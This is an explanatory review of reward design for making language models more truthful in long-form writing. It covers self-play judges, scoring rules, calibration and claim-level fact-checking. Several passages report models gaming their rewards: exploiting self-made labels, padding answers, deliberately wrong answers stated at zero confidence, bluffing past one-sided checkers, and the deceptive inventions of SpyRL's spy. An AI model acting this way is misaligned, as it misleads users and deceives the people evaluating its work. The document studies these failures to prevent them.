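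In their experiments, performance rose and then fell under every such reward. The timing of the fall depended mainly on how well the model's initial confidence matched correctness, and less on engineering choices. Training on small sets of problems avoided the collapse. A review, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), also reports that training on majority votes can help at first and then collapse as the model learns to exploit its own labels. Asking the model for a verdict instead of a vote does not solve the problem. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), self-play raised the share of answers a model accepted from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed at about 20%.

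### A small leak in the filter

A filter for essay prompts would make mistakes, so it matters how many the self-play loop can tolerate. Pu and colleagues tested this by letting each bad task through with a fixed probability, using the version in which neither reward depended on the interpreter. When 5% of bad tasks got through from the start, the gap between agreement and accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on held-out problems fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. Held-out accuracy was 0.651 when 20% got through and 0.004 when 40% did.

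A developer could easily have missed that collapse, because the model with the 40% leak scored 0.329 on a broader mix of programming tests, slightly above its score before training. The first warning was the gap on the training tasks, which can't be measured without the right answers.

A 5% leak did more harm when it was introduced late. Pu and colleagues trained a model with a strict filter for 150 steps before introducing the leak. Until step 400 the model kept pace with one that had the strict filter throughout, but by step 500 its accuracy was 0.48, against 0.69 with the strict filter. Oddly, the same leak did almost no harm when it was there from the beginning. Chance differences between runs may explain part of this, but the result doesn't support the idea that a trained model can cope with a looser filter.

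Progress did not continue indefinitely with the strict filter either. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks entered the pool, because few were at a difficulty the solver could still learn from. Loosening the filter did not help with this.

Essay prompts have no check equivalent to running a program twice, so a person or a model would have to screen them and could easily let through more than one bad task in twenty.

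### Giving the judge a document that the solver lacks

The main attempts to extend self-play to open-ended work all start from text that the model did not write. In SCOPE, by Kwan and colleagues, the proposer reads a Wikipedia article and writes a task based on it, such as a long question, a summary or a plan. A copy of the original model, which training leaves unchanged, acts as judge. It reads the article and writes a rubric, a list of criteria for marking the response. The solver sees only the task and has to search for the information it needs. The judge is no more capable than the solver was at the start, but it can base its marking on the article.

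The judge also rejects tasks that are unrelated to the article or that do not clearly identify their subject. The solver then trains only on tasks where its average rubric score is between 0.2 and 0.8, and the proposer's reward is highest when that average is 0.5.

After three rounds, Qwen2.5-7B's average score on eight open-ended benchmarks rose from 24.4 to 34.8. Two other models gained 5.4 and 7.8 points. Training Qwen2.5-7B instead on about 9,000 ready-made prompts, with rubrics from stronger models, raised its average to 33.4.

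A judge model awards these scores for overall quality, and accuracy is only part of that. Seven sets of short questions with known answers give better evidence about truth. Qwen2.5-7B's score on these rose from 45.9 to 59.7, although its training included no such questions. But the models could search while answering, and some of the gain came from better searching. To separate searching from answer-writing, Kwan and colleagues had an earlier version of Qwen3-8B write answers using a later version's searches. This raised accuracy on questions that link several facts by 3.6 points, while upgrading only the answer-writing raised it by 0.9 points. A model that searches better will make fewer mistakes, but it may still invent something when the search finds nothing.

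The method depends heavily on its safeguards. With all of them in place, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 37.7 to 43.1. Without the checks on tasks, the proposer drifted into generic requests barely related to the article, and the solver ended at 37.4. Without a length penalty, the solver wrote increasingly long answers, which the judge tended to prefer, and training collapsed at 32.8. Using a smaller model to write the rubrics lowered the average by 2.8 points, often because it left out the dates, sums of money and names in the article. Changing the size of the marking model moved the average by only 0.7 points.

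A judge with Garside's letter could write a criterion requiring the museum's biography to credit Agnes Pell. SCOPE could then penalise an omission that an ordinary fact-check would miss. It would not penalise the invented quarrel unless the rubric also had a criterion against unsupported claims.

*Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks* (Huang, Chou and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method, POP. One model sets the task, writes up to 32 responses, writes the rubric and marks the responses. The outside information is a medical article, a book description or a web page, which the model sees when it sets the task and writes the rubric but not when it responds. Training uses only the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each task.

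The gains on 500 health questions were modest. A base model improved from 26.7 to 29.6, and a version already trained as an assistant improved from 40.4 to 41.1. Huang and colleagues compared the model's ranking of responses with that of a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, and found a correlation of only 0.34, where 1 is perfect agreement. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses were easier to tell apart, and the two models put them in the same order 85% of the time.

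When the model wrote its rubrics without the document, that figure was still 82%, so the outside text contributed less to the marking than the design would lead one to expect. The comparison also treats GPT-4o-mini's judgments as correct. On three tests of factual knowledge and common misconceptions, the health-trained models' scores changed by less than two points. POP improved judges' ratings of the responses, but there is little sign that it made the models more truthful.

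### Games whose answer is known by design

*From RLVR to RLSVR* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents SpyRL, which adapts a party game so that judgements about the writing can be checked against a known answer. Five copies of a model each summarise the same report or write a story from the same prompt. Four receive the full text, and the fifth, the spy, receives it with 20% missing. All five then read the results and vote on which copy is the spy. The program running the game chose the spy, so it can mark every vote as right or wrong.

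The writers' rewards depend on how many votes they receive. If the spy gets mₛ votes, another writer gets mⱼ, and the four writers with the full text average m̄, the rewards are

spy: −β(mₛ − m̄)

other writer: (β/4)(mₛ − m̄) − λ(mⱼ − m̄)

where β and λ set how much each comparison counts. Suppose both are 1, the spy gets three votes, and two of the other writers get one each. The spy earns −2.5, the two suspected writers earn 0.125 each, and the two whom nobody suspected earn 1.125 each. The rewards always add up to zero. Before training on them, Wang and colleagues adjust for the spy's built-in disadvantage.

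The known answer makes the voters' rewards exact, but the writers' rewards still depend on the voters' judgement. Voters may flag a complete but clumsy summary or miss a gap in a polished one. Still, in 100 games of each kind, GPT-4o tended to rank responses with more votes lower. In a blind comparison on one set of prompts, ten doctoral students preferred the trained four-billion-parameter model's stories to the untrained model's 80% of the time. On the same set, SpyRL did about as well as training on rubric scores from GPT-4o, winning 49% of comparisons with GPT-4o as judge.

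These are measures of quality. The spy is missing a fifth of the text and gets a higher reward if nobody notices, so it has a reason to invent plausible details that will get past the voters. Wang and colleagues write that one stage of training encourages outputs that are "both higher-quality and more deceptive". Voters with the full report can catch a summary that contradicts it, which gives some protection, but a story prompt contains much less to contradict.

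SpyRL also adds to the evidence that mathematical training carries over poorly to writing. Wang and colleagues ran a version of the game in which the players set and solved mathematics problems. GPT-4o rated the resulting model's stories above the untrained model's only 41% of the time, whereas a model trained on summaries won 59% of its comparisons.

*Hallucination Self-Play* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) deals with invention directly, though it trains a detector rather than a writer. A generator receives a question and a document, and tries to write an answer that the document contradicts or does not support. The detector tries to recognise such answers. The generator is rewarded more when the detector catches it less often, but gets no reward if the detector never catches it, as is usual for a proposer.

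The generator can earn its reward without hallucinating. If it writes a faithful answer, the detector correctly finds no hallucination, but the scoring counts this as a failure to catch one. Yang and colleagues therefore reward the generator only if its response omits the known correct answer or names something that appears in neither the question nor the document. They also penalise refusals and empty replies. Without the two conditions on the reward, the generator received the full reward of 1.0, yet none of the ten responses that the researchers checked by hand contained a hallucination. With every safeguard in place, 90% did, a large difference, though ten responses is a small sample.

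Three rounds of self-play raised a seven-billion-parameter detector's F1 from 67.4 to 74.3. F1 is a score out of 100 that combines how many hallucinations the detector finds with how often it is right when it flags one. Reinforcement learning on human-labelled examples, without self-play, raised the same starting detector to 70.1. GPT-4o scored 74.5. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, two rounds against a generator that also kept improving raised the detector's score on another set of tests from 82.5 to 84.4, while two rounds against a fixed generator lowered it to 73.6.

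Yang and colleagues describe the process as free of external supervision, but this is true only in a narrow sense. People labelled the hallucinations used to prepare the detector, and the self-play itself relies on documents and on questions with known answers. This outside information brings the method closer to measuring truth than SCOPE, POP or SpyRL, but it still measures faithfulness to a document. Given the museum's folder, a good detector should flag Garside's quarrel with the chairman, which is not in the folder. It should also flag the apprenticeship in Salford, even if the registers would confirm it, and it would pass the sentence about the patent.

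## How scoring decides between guessing and admitting uncertainty

After a detector finds an invented claim, the reward designer still has to decide how heavily to penalize it. A model that lacks a fact can guess or admit that it doesn't know, and the scoring determines which gets more reward on average.

### Why guessing pays

Suppose a right answer scores 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. A model with probability p of being right earns p on average by answering and 0 by declining, so guessing never scores worse on average. For example, naming a random day for a stranger's birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point. More generally, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that declining is never the best response, whatever a test-taker believes about the answer key. The proof assumes only that some answer would score, which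 gives at least one guess a positive chance of being right.

When a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn the same reward, GRPO pushes the model towards guessing. If four attempts at a question produce a lucky guess, a wrong guess and two replies of "I don't know", only the lucky guess gets a positive advantage, and training discourages each honest reply as much as the wrong guess.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for admitting ignorance. The exception, WildBench, is the closest to open-ended writing, since it uses real users' requests. Judge models score the replies out of 10. Under its instructions, a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations gets 5 or 6, and one that doesn't meaningfully help the user gets 3 or 4. "I don't know"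 may therefore score lower than a partly invented answer.

The traditional remedy, familiar from some school exams, is to subtract points for wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs L points, answering earns p − (1 − p)L on average, which is more than 0 when p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, the examiner sets

L = t / (1 − t)

| Threshold t | Penalty L | Average score if 60% sure | Average score if 80% sure |
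|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

The 2025 paper lists a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its own formula gives 3, as does the 2026 version. Both papers propose stating the penalty in the question, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and abstain otherwise.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the company's announcement of the first paper, illustrates the problem with two of its own models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong, and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. The older model scores higher on accuracy alone. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, the older model scores −51 per 100 questions and the newer one −4. Declining every question would score 0, slightly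 better than the newer model.

The newer model, GPT-5-mini, seems to have had lower accuracy because it declined to answer, not because it knew less. When Kalai and colleagues reran the comparison and told both models to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%.

They also tested a simple safeguard on four leading models of 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice and declined if it judged the two answers inconsistent. This reduced errors in all four but also reduced accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini, so a developer watching only accuracy would reject it. When the question stated a penalty of 1, the safeguard improved every model's score. The models declined more often as the stated penalty rose, but not often enough. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of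 3 and 9.

### Rewarding an honest statement of confidence

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained a four-billion-parameter model the same way, by stating a penalty and then applying it. They used mathematics problems and chose t at random for each one. This worked badly. How often the model declined to answer hardly changed with t, and it declined too often even at t = 0, where a wrong guess carries no penalty.

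Asking the model to state its confidence as a number worked better. The model writes an answer and a confidence c between 0 and 1, and users can ignore any answer whose c is below their own threshold. The reward must favor an honest c. A scoring rule is proper if stating the true probability gives the best average score, and strictly proper if every other number gives a worse one.

The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, is strictly proper. It charges (c − v)², where v is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the true chance of being right is p, the average charge is

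p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The model's stated confidence c affects only the (c − p)² term of the average penalty, where p is its chance of being right. That term is smallest when c = p. If the model has a 60% chance of being right, stating 0.6 gives an average penalty of 0.24, while stating 0.9 gives 0.33. The square is essential because if the penalty were the plain distance between c and the outcome v (1 if right, 0 if wrong), the model could reduce its average penalty from 0.48 to 0.40 by stating 1 instead of 0.6.

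Wu and colleagues derive their reward from the penalties for wrong answers. They rescale the payments to 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for declining, which leaves the break-even point at t. They then suppose that the model answers whenever c is at least t, and average the payment over all thresholds from 0 to 1. The result is

R = 2cv − c² = v − (c − v)²

This score gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, then subtracts the Brier penalty. At confidence 0.9, a right answer scores 0.99 and a wrong one scores −0.81. At confidence 0.5, the scores are 0.75 and −0.25.

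The table shows results on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems. Calibration error measures the typical gap between stated confidence and accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column gives the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, which would be 0.5 if confidence were unrelated to correctness.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Right answer ranked above wrong |
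|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 29% | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Trained on right-or-wrong reward | 36% | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Trained on the Brier-based reward | 40% | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5, for comparison | 68% | 0.16 | 0.71 |

The small model became better than GPT-5 at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, at no cost in accuracy.

The transfer to factual questions was weaker. On SimpleQA, the model trained only on mathematics still answered only 6% of questions correctly. Its calibration error fell from 0.82 to 0.46, and its chance of ranking a right answer above a wrong one rose from 0.56 to 0.70. The improvement supports Wu and colleagues' conclusion that calibration is a skill separate from knowledge. But a model that is nearly always wrong and whose confidence is off by about 46 percentage points would still mislead anyone who relied on that confidence.

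### Confidence rewards that pay for wrong answers

Under the Brier formula, a model whose stated confidence exactly matches its probability p of being correct still receives an expected penalty of p(1 − p), which falls to zero when p is 0. A model can therefore avoid the penalty by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*.

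Adding a point for correctness helps only if the Brier penalty isn't too large. With both terms, the reward is v − k(c − v)², where v is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, c is the stated confidence, and k is the weight on the penalty. A model that has probability p of being right and states that confidence earns p − kp(1 − p) on average. With k = 1 this is p², so a better chance of being right always earns more. With k = 2 it is p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below one half. If the model has a 40% chance of being right, an honest attempt then earns −0.08 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence earns 0.

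Tan and colleagues set three conditions for a safe reward. Higher confidence must raise the reward for a right answer and lower it for a wrong one, the scoring rule must be proper, and the highest achievable average reward must rise with the chance of being right. They prove that averaging penalties over thresholds, as Wu and colleagues do, meets these conditions if every threshold gets some weight.

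They then trained a three-billion-parameter model with safe and unsafe rewards. The first three columns below give accuracy on reading questions from which they had removed two source passages at random, so that the harder questions lack relevant material. The last column covers the easier part of a mathematics set. The "Log" reward is one point for a right answer, plus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome.

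| Reward | Reading, easy | Reading, medium | Reading, hard | Mathematics, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| Correctness and Brier, k = 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| Correctness and Brier, k = 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Correctness and log | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Brier alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With k = 2, the model lost about a sixth of its accuracy on the easy reading questions and over half on the hard ones, which is consistent with it giving up more often on hard questions. Some of its replies were just "Unknown" with confidence 0. That reply misleads nobody, but the model gave it to questions that it could often have answered. The incentive doesn't always have this effect. On another mathematics set, k = 2 hardly changed accuracy even on hard questions, which the model got right only about a third of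 the time.

### When a checker can confirm only one verdict

These rewards assume that someone can mark every answer. Sometimes a checker can confirm one verdict but not its opposite. If a model calls a program buggy and supplies an input that makes it fail, running the program on that input confirms the bug. Tests can't confirm the verdict "correct", since a buggy program may pass them. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), Bottman and Oblomkov work out when a reward based on such one-sided checks teaches a model to bluff, that is, to call a buggy program correct.

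The model receives a reward of b for the verdict that nobody checks. For the opposite verdict, it receives r if it supplies a valid certificate, such as an input that exposes the bug, and 0 if the certificate fails. The success rate p is the share of the model's certificates that the checker accepts.

On a buggy program, a bluff earns b for certain and an honest attempt earns pr on average. If k of the n answers in a GRPO group are bluffs, the expected average reward is [kb + (n − k)pr]/n. Subtracting it from each payment gives the expected advantages:

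bluff: ((n − k)/n) × (b − pr)

attempt: (k/n) × (pr − b)

In any group that contains both, training therefore favours attempts when pr is greater than b and bluffs when it is smaller. Honesty should survive if

pr/b > 1

In the main experiments p was 0.77 before training, so if the reward for a bluff is 1, the reward for a valid certificate must exceed 1/0.77, or about 1.30, for attempts to have a higher expected reward than bluffs. If the certificate reward is 1.2 and half the group bluffs, attempts average 0.924 and the whole group averages 0.962, so each bluff has an expected advantage of +0.038 and each attempt −0.038. These advantages are small, but their signs are the same in every mixed group. With a certificate reward of 1.4, attempts average 1.078 and the signs reverse.

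This calculation leaves out GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation σ, as Bottman and Oblomkov did in their training. They calculate that including the division would lower the threshold to r = b in their main setting, so a developer using the standard formula can't simply copy their figure.

Most of their experiments use Datalog, a simple logical language. Each problem gives some facts and rules and asks whether a goal follows from them. "Derivable" is the verdict that earns b without proof, and "underivable" needs a list of everything that does follow. They also trained two models on Python programs and one on school mathematics. They counted a run as surviving if the model still gave the honest verdict at least 60% of the time at the end, and as collapsed if it did so at most 20% of the time. In all seven combinations of model and task, no run with pr/b above 1 ended in collapse.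 (A classifier fitted to the Datalog model's internal activations before training could still tell the two kinds of problem apart after a collapse, which is their reason for calling the behaviour bluffing.)

The mathematics runs connect this threshold to the penalties that Kalai and colleagues propose. A right answer scored 1, "I don't know" scored 0 and a wrong answer lost L. Adding L to every reward leaves the advantages unchanged, so declining is now the certain option, with b = L and r = 1 + L. The model should keep answering if L is less than p/(1 − p), which is the earlier rule with the model's average accuracy in place of its confidence. The model was right on 70% of the questions it answered, so the limit was about 2.3. Two runs with a penalty of roughly 9 ended with the model declining almost everything, while one run at roughly 3 kept answering. A penalty that works well in a test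 can therefore teach a model to decline almost every question if a developer uses it unchanged as a reward.

#### The early dip and the ceiling

The comparison of pr with b considers only buggy programs. The training data also contains correct programs, on which "correct" is the right verdict, and learning to say so there makes the model more likely to say it about buggy ones. With this spillover included, an update favours honesty when

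p̃r/b > 1 + κ, where κ = s × (Wₒd) / (Wₜb)

Here p̃ is the success rate, weighted towards the programs on which the model still gives both verdicts. Wₜ and Wₒ measure how undecided the model is about the buggy and the correct programs, respectively. Both are sums of h(1 − h), where h is the chance that the model answers "buggy". The extra reward for the right verdict on a correct program is d, and s measures how strongly an update on one kind of program affects the other. The result is an approximation for small updates that replaces the separate interactions between programs with averages.

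κ is large at the start, when the model is undecided about many correct programs, and shrinks as the model settles them. A run just above the threshold should therefore become less honest before it recovers. In the main Datalog setting, runs with pr/b at 1.07 and 1.25 fell from 99% honest to between 84% and 94%, then climbed back to at least 94%. The dip was much deeper with Python. At 1.25, the honest verdict almost disappeared and was still recovering when training stopped, so a developer who looked only at the early results would have thought the reward had failed.

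Removing the correct programs from the training data eliminated the dip in the only run that did this. But training then gave the model no incentive to call any program correct, and within 30 steps the share of correct programs it recognised fell from 80% to 0%.

The spillover also occurs in the other direction. If the reward for exposing bugs is very high, the model starts to call correct programs buggy, so the reward for honesty should have an upper limit. Bottman and Oblomkov calculated this limit as a pr/b of about 2.2 for the two Python models. At a ratio of 2, both models recognised correct programs about as often after training as before, at 79% and 78%. At a ratio of 3, the figures fell to 45% and 52%.

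#### Why random payment fails

A model can also survive slightly below the threshold because its success rate changes during training. Bottman and Oblomkov isolated this effect with a control called the lottery. It gave a reward of r for an honest verdict with probability equal to the model's initial success rate, whether or not the certificate was valid. The lottery and the checker gave the same average reward at first, but only the checker gave more reward for better certificates.

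At an initial pr/b of 0.95, all four runs with the checker became much less honest and then recovered, ending between 68% and 85%. All four lottery runs collapsed. With the checker, the success rate rose from 0.77 to about 0.86, which raised pr/b to about 1.06. To recover, the certificates have to improve before the model stops attempting them. At an initial pr/b of 0.80, they did not improve in time, even with the checker. Across nine matched pairs below the threshold, five runs with the checker survived and two were undecided, while every lottery run collapsed.

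They also tested the idea more fairly by recording a forecast in advance. For harder Datalog problems at a ratio of 0.92, they forecast a 4–13% chance of winning the race for each of three runs with the checker. None won, though all three ended well above the lottery runs.

For writing, the checker would probably be a fallible judge. If the judge accepts good and bad certificates equally often, the reward doesn't depend on certificate quality, even if the average reward is right.

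#### Generous, then cut

Given this race, developers who want a low r could first train with the checker at a high r/b, which raises the success rate and gets the model past the dip. They could then lower r once the success rate is high enough to keep pr/b above 1.

On the harder Datalog problems, a first training phase that rewarded only valid certificates raised p from 0.66 to 0.77. Bottman and Oblomkov then set r/b to 1.39, which gave the original model a ratio of 0.92 and the improved model a ratio of 1.07. In three runs, the improved model never fell below 67% honest and ended at 78–82%. The original model, trained with the lower reward from the start, fell to 4–15% honest and ended at 20–47%. The three runs of the improved model all started from the same model, so they are not fully independent.

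The main lesson, to keep the check and measure p before choosing the rewards, seems sound, but the numbers may not hold in other settings. The models had at most 3.8 billion parameters, training lasted at most 200 steps, and many results come from a single run. Nobody has tested the threshold on open-ended tasks.

A second model could review the Garside biography and either pass it or object by quoting a line from the museum's folder that the draft contradicts or conceals. A program can confirm that the line exists, but someone still has to judge whether it supports the objection. If the reviewer's objections succeed 77% of the time and a pass scores 1, a successful objection should score more than 1.30. The letter about Agnes Pell would be good evidence for an objection. The quarrel with the chairman is harder to challenge because no line in the folder contradicts it.

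### Confidence statements inside a long text

Every rule so far needs either correctness labels for at least some outputs or a checker for certificates. A proper scoring rule trains the model to predict the label v, so systematic errors in v distort the model's stated confidence. If a judge accepts 90% of plausible fabrications as true, the model maximizes its expected score by stating 0.9 confidence in them, which is well calibrated to the judge's labels but badly calibrated to whether the claims are true.

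Long texts also raise the question of what to label. Kalai and colleagues suggest that their framework can cover a biography if any falsehood makes the whole response an error, though they add that counting degrees of error would be natural. The strict version heavily penalizes long texts. If a draft contains 30 independent claims and each has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is only 21%. At a threshold of 0.5, the model should decline to write the draft. It could include 13 such claims and stay above the threshold, but not 14, however useful the others might be to the curator.

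*LoVeC* (2025) instead asks the model for a confidence score after each statement. A fact-checking procedure gives every statement a factuality score f, and the reward for a stated confidence c rises with

f log c + (1 − f) log(1 − c)

Confidence and factuality both start as whole numbers from 0 to 10 and are rescaled to between 0 and 1. If a statement is fully correct, a confidence of 0.9 scores −0.11 and a confidence of 0.5 scores −0.69. If it is false, a confidence of 0.9 scores −2.30. The average score is highest when confidence equals the expected factuality, so the scoring rule is proper.

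But Tan and colleagues found that a logarithmic score on its own drove accuracy to almost zero. In a biography, it would favour any statement whose truth is easy to predict, from platitudes to obvious falsehoods given a confidence of 0. *LoVeC* combines the score with rewards for informativeness and format, which should help. The method also needs a fact-check of every statement, and getting one is a separate problem.

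Wu and colleagues tried to avoid using labels for individual claims. Their model gives a confidence for each step of a mathematical solution, and training uses only whether the final answer is right. One version multiplies the confidences together and applies the Brier-based reward to the product. This can hide overconfidence, since ten steps at 80% each multiply to only 11%, a reasonable figure for a solution that is probably wrong. The other version uses the lowest confidence in the solution, so the model can reach 11% only by giving at least one step a confidence that low.

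When GPT-5 judged each step, the chance that a correct step had a higher confidence than an incorrect one rose from 0.62 to 0.74 with the product and to 0.79 with the minimum. The calibration error with the minimum was still 0.26. So a single label for a whole solution carries some information about its steps, but not enough to make the confidence for each step reliable.

A biography lacks even this weak label, because correct dates don't show whether the account of the quarrel is true. The museum could still check the dates and use the results to score the confidence the model states for each one in its covering note. None of these rules would penalize the sentence about the patent, because a model could state full confidence in it and earn the highest possible reward.

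## Splitting a long answer into claims and checking them against evidence

*LoVeC* scores a model's confidence in each statement of a biography. This requires finding out which statements are true. The usual method is to split the text into short claims and look for evidence on each one.

In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) split biographies into claims and measured precision, the share of claims that a chosen source supports. They asked three commercial systems for biographies of 183 people and paid freelancers to check every claim against Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported 58% of ChatGPT's claims overall, but the figure fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. The biographies averaged 26 to 41 claims, depending on the system, and each cost about $4 to check, so the researchers also built an automatic version.

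SAFE, a later method that *HalluLens* (2025) describes, uses a language model and Google searches. Both methods extract everything in a text, including opinions that no evidence could settle. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, therefore restricted the check to verifiable claims. Their procedure has five steps:

1. A language model reads the text sentence by sentence and lists the verifiable claims, skipping advice, fiction and opinion.
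2. It uses the neighbouring sentences to make each claim understandable alone, for example by replacing "he" with a name.
3. A program enters each claim into Google and keeps up to ten results.
4. A language model marks the claim as supported if the results back every part of it, and as unsupported otherwise.
5. A formula combines the marks.

If S of the T claims have support, the formula is

P = S/T, R = min(S/K, 1), F1@K = 2PR/(P + R)

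P is precision, and R is a proxy for recall, the share of relevant information that the text includes. Nobody can list every fact that belongs in an answer, so K is the median number of claims in various models' answers to similar prompts.

For the Garside biography, the museum's folder can replace Google as the evidence. The five sentences contain six claims:

| Claim | Mark |
|---|---|
| Garside joined the waterworks in 1893 | Supported |
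| Garside served his apprenticeship with a pump maker in Salford | Unsupported |
| Garside resigned from the waterworks in 1911 | Supported |
| Garside resigned because of a quarrel with the chairman | Unsupported |
| The pumping station at Mill Lane is Garside's work | Unsupported |
| The 1904 patent for the valve bears Garside's name alone | Supported |

The extractor should skip the opinion that Mill Lane is graceful, but the same sentence presupposes that Garside built it, which is a verifiable claim. Three of the six claims have support, so precision is 0.5. If K is 6, F1@K is also 0.5.

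### Raising the score without improving the biography

Suppose the checker can also consult an encyclopedia, and the model tries four other drafts.

| Draft | Supported claims | Precision | F1@6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original | 3 of 6 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Only that Garside joined in 1893 | 1 of 1 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| Six safe generalities, such as that he worked at a waterworks and was there in the 1890s | 6 of 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
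| His joining date and five facts about sluice valves | 6 of 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Both dates, the patent, and Garside's crediting of the design to Pell | 4 of 4 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The curator would want the last draft, but it has the same precision as a single sentence. F1@K penalises the single sentence, but it also ranks the generalities and the padding about valves above the draft that credits Pell.

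*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of padding in early experiments. When asked who Leon Wildes was, a model replied that he was an immigration attorney and then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

### Precision, detail and relevance in one reward

Their answer was a reward with three terms:

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μB

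F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. The first term is close to precision, and the second rewards detail, with each extra supported claim adding less than the one before. B is 1 if a judge model prefers the response to one from the starting model, and 0 otherwise. λ is the weight on detail, and μ is the weight on relevance. A response in the wrong format gets a reward of −1.

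VeriScore took about two minutes per response, far too slow for training. Chen and colleagues sent all of a response's sentences to the extractor at once, verified all the claims together and ran the searches in parallel, which cut the time to under five seconds. The checking alone occupied 32 high-end GPUs. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes an alternative that needs less compute, *VeriFastScore* (2025), in which one small model extracts and verifies all the claims in about a single pass.

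The starting model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It first learned to imitate the most precise of ten sampled responses to each of about 3,000 questions. It then trained with GRPO on about 4,000 more questions, with four responses to each and without dividing advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards. The six test sets range from biographies to real users' requests. In the table, detail is the number of supported claims per response, and the last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's response to the starting model's.

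| Test set | Precision (%) | Detail | Preferred (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 60.0 → 79.4 | 36.8 → 37.2 | 65.2 |
| FAVA | 48.3 → 70.3 | 30.7 → 30.8 | 51.3 |
| AlpacaFact | 60.2 → 79.7 | 30.7 → 36.9 | 50.4 |
| Biography | 25.9 → 47.1 | 10.3 → 14.8 | 59.8 |
| Factory (hard) | 22.2 → 54.8 | 7.8 → 20.2 | 47.1 |
| FactBench (hard) | 53.3 → 77.1 | 28.3 → 34.3 | 52.8 |
| Average | 45.0 → 68.1 | 23.5 → 29.0 | 54.4 |

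Precision rose by at least 19 points on every set, but the gain in detail varied much more. It was close to zero on LongFact and FAVA, and largest on Factory, the only set where GPT-4o preferred the starting model. Training on fixed pairs of better and worse responses, without GRPO, reached almost the same average precision (67.8%), but GPT-4o preferred those responses only 37.8% of the time.

The model in the table did not use the detail term at all, since λ was 0 and μ was 0.1. Chen and colleagues' other runs show why they left it out:

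| Terms in the reward | Precision (%) | Detail | Preferred (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 69.7 | 30.0 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1 | 32.8 | 51.8 |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0 | 44.2 | 45.7 |

The second run has the highest precision and the lowest preference score. The researchers found that the model had added general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question. A developer who tracked only precision and detail would have chosen the least preferred of the five models.

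Responses did not get shorter even when the reward contained only the precision term. The extra 1 in the denominator may have helped, because one supported claim out of one scores 0.5, while six out of six scores 0.86. But the extra 1 also rewards padding. With λ at 0 and μ at 0.1, the draft that credits Pell scores 0.8, or 0.9 if the judge prefers it. A draft with twelve supported claims, eleven of them about valves, scores 0.92 even if the judge rejects it.

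VeriScore computed both the reward and the test scores, though with different underlying models, and nobody checked the scores by hand. Amatya, Setty and colleagues tried to reproduce the gains in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026). Precision on biographies rose only from 35.8% to 36.9%, and supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9 per response. They used a tenth of the published training steps and adjusted only a small set of added parameters, so their result is weak evidence against the full method.

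More troubling, their analysis found that the reward increased with the number of true but irrelevant claims in a biography. Such claims appeared in 36% of the trained model's biographies, but this was at the low end of the range for the compared methods that produced long biographies. The short training run therefore does not show that the model learned to pad its biographies.

### When every claim has to pass

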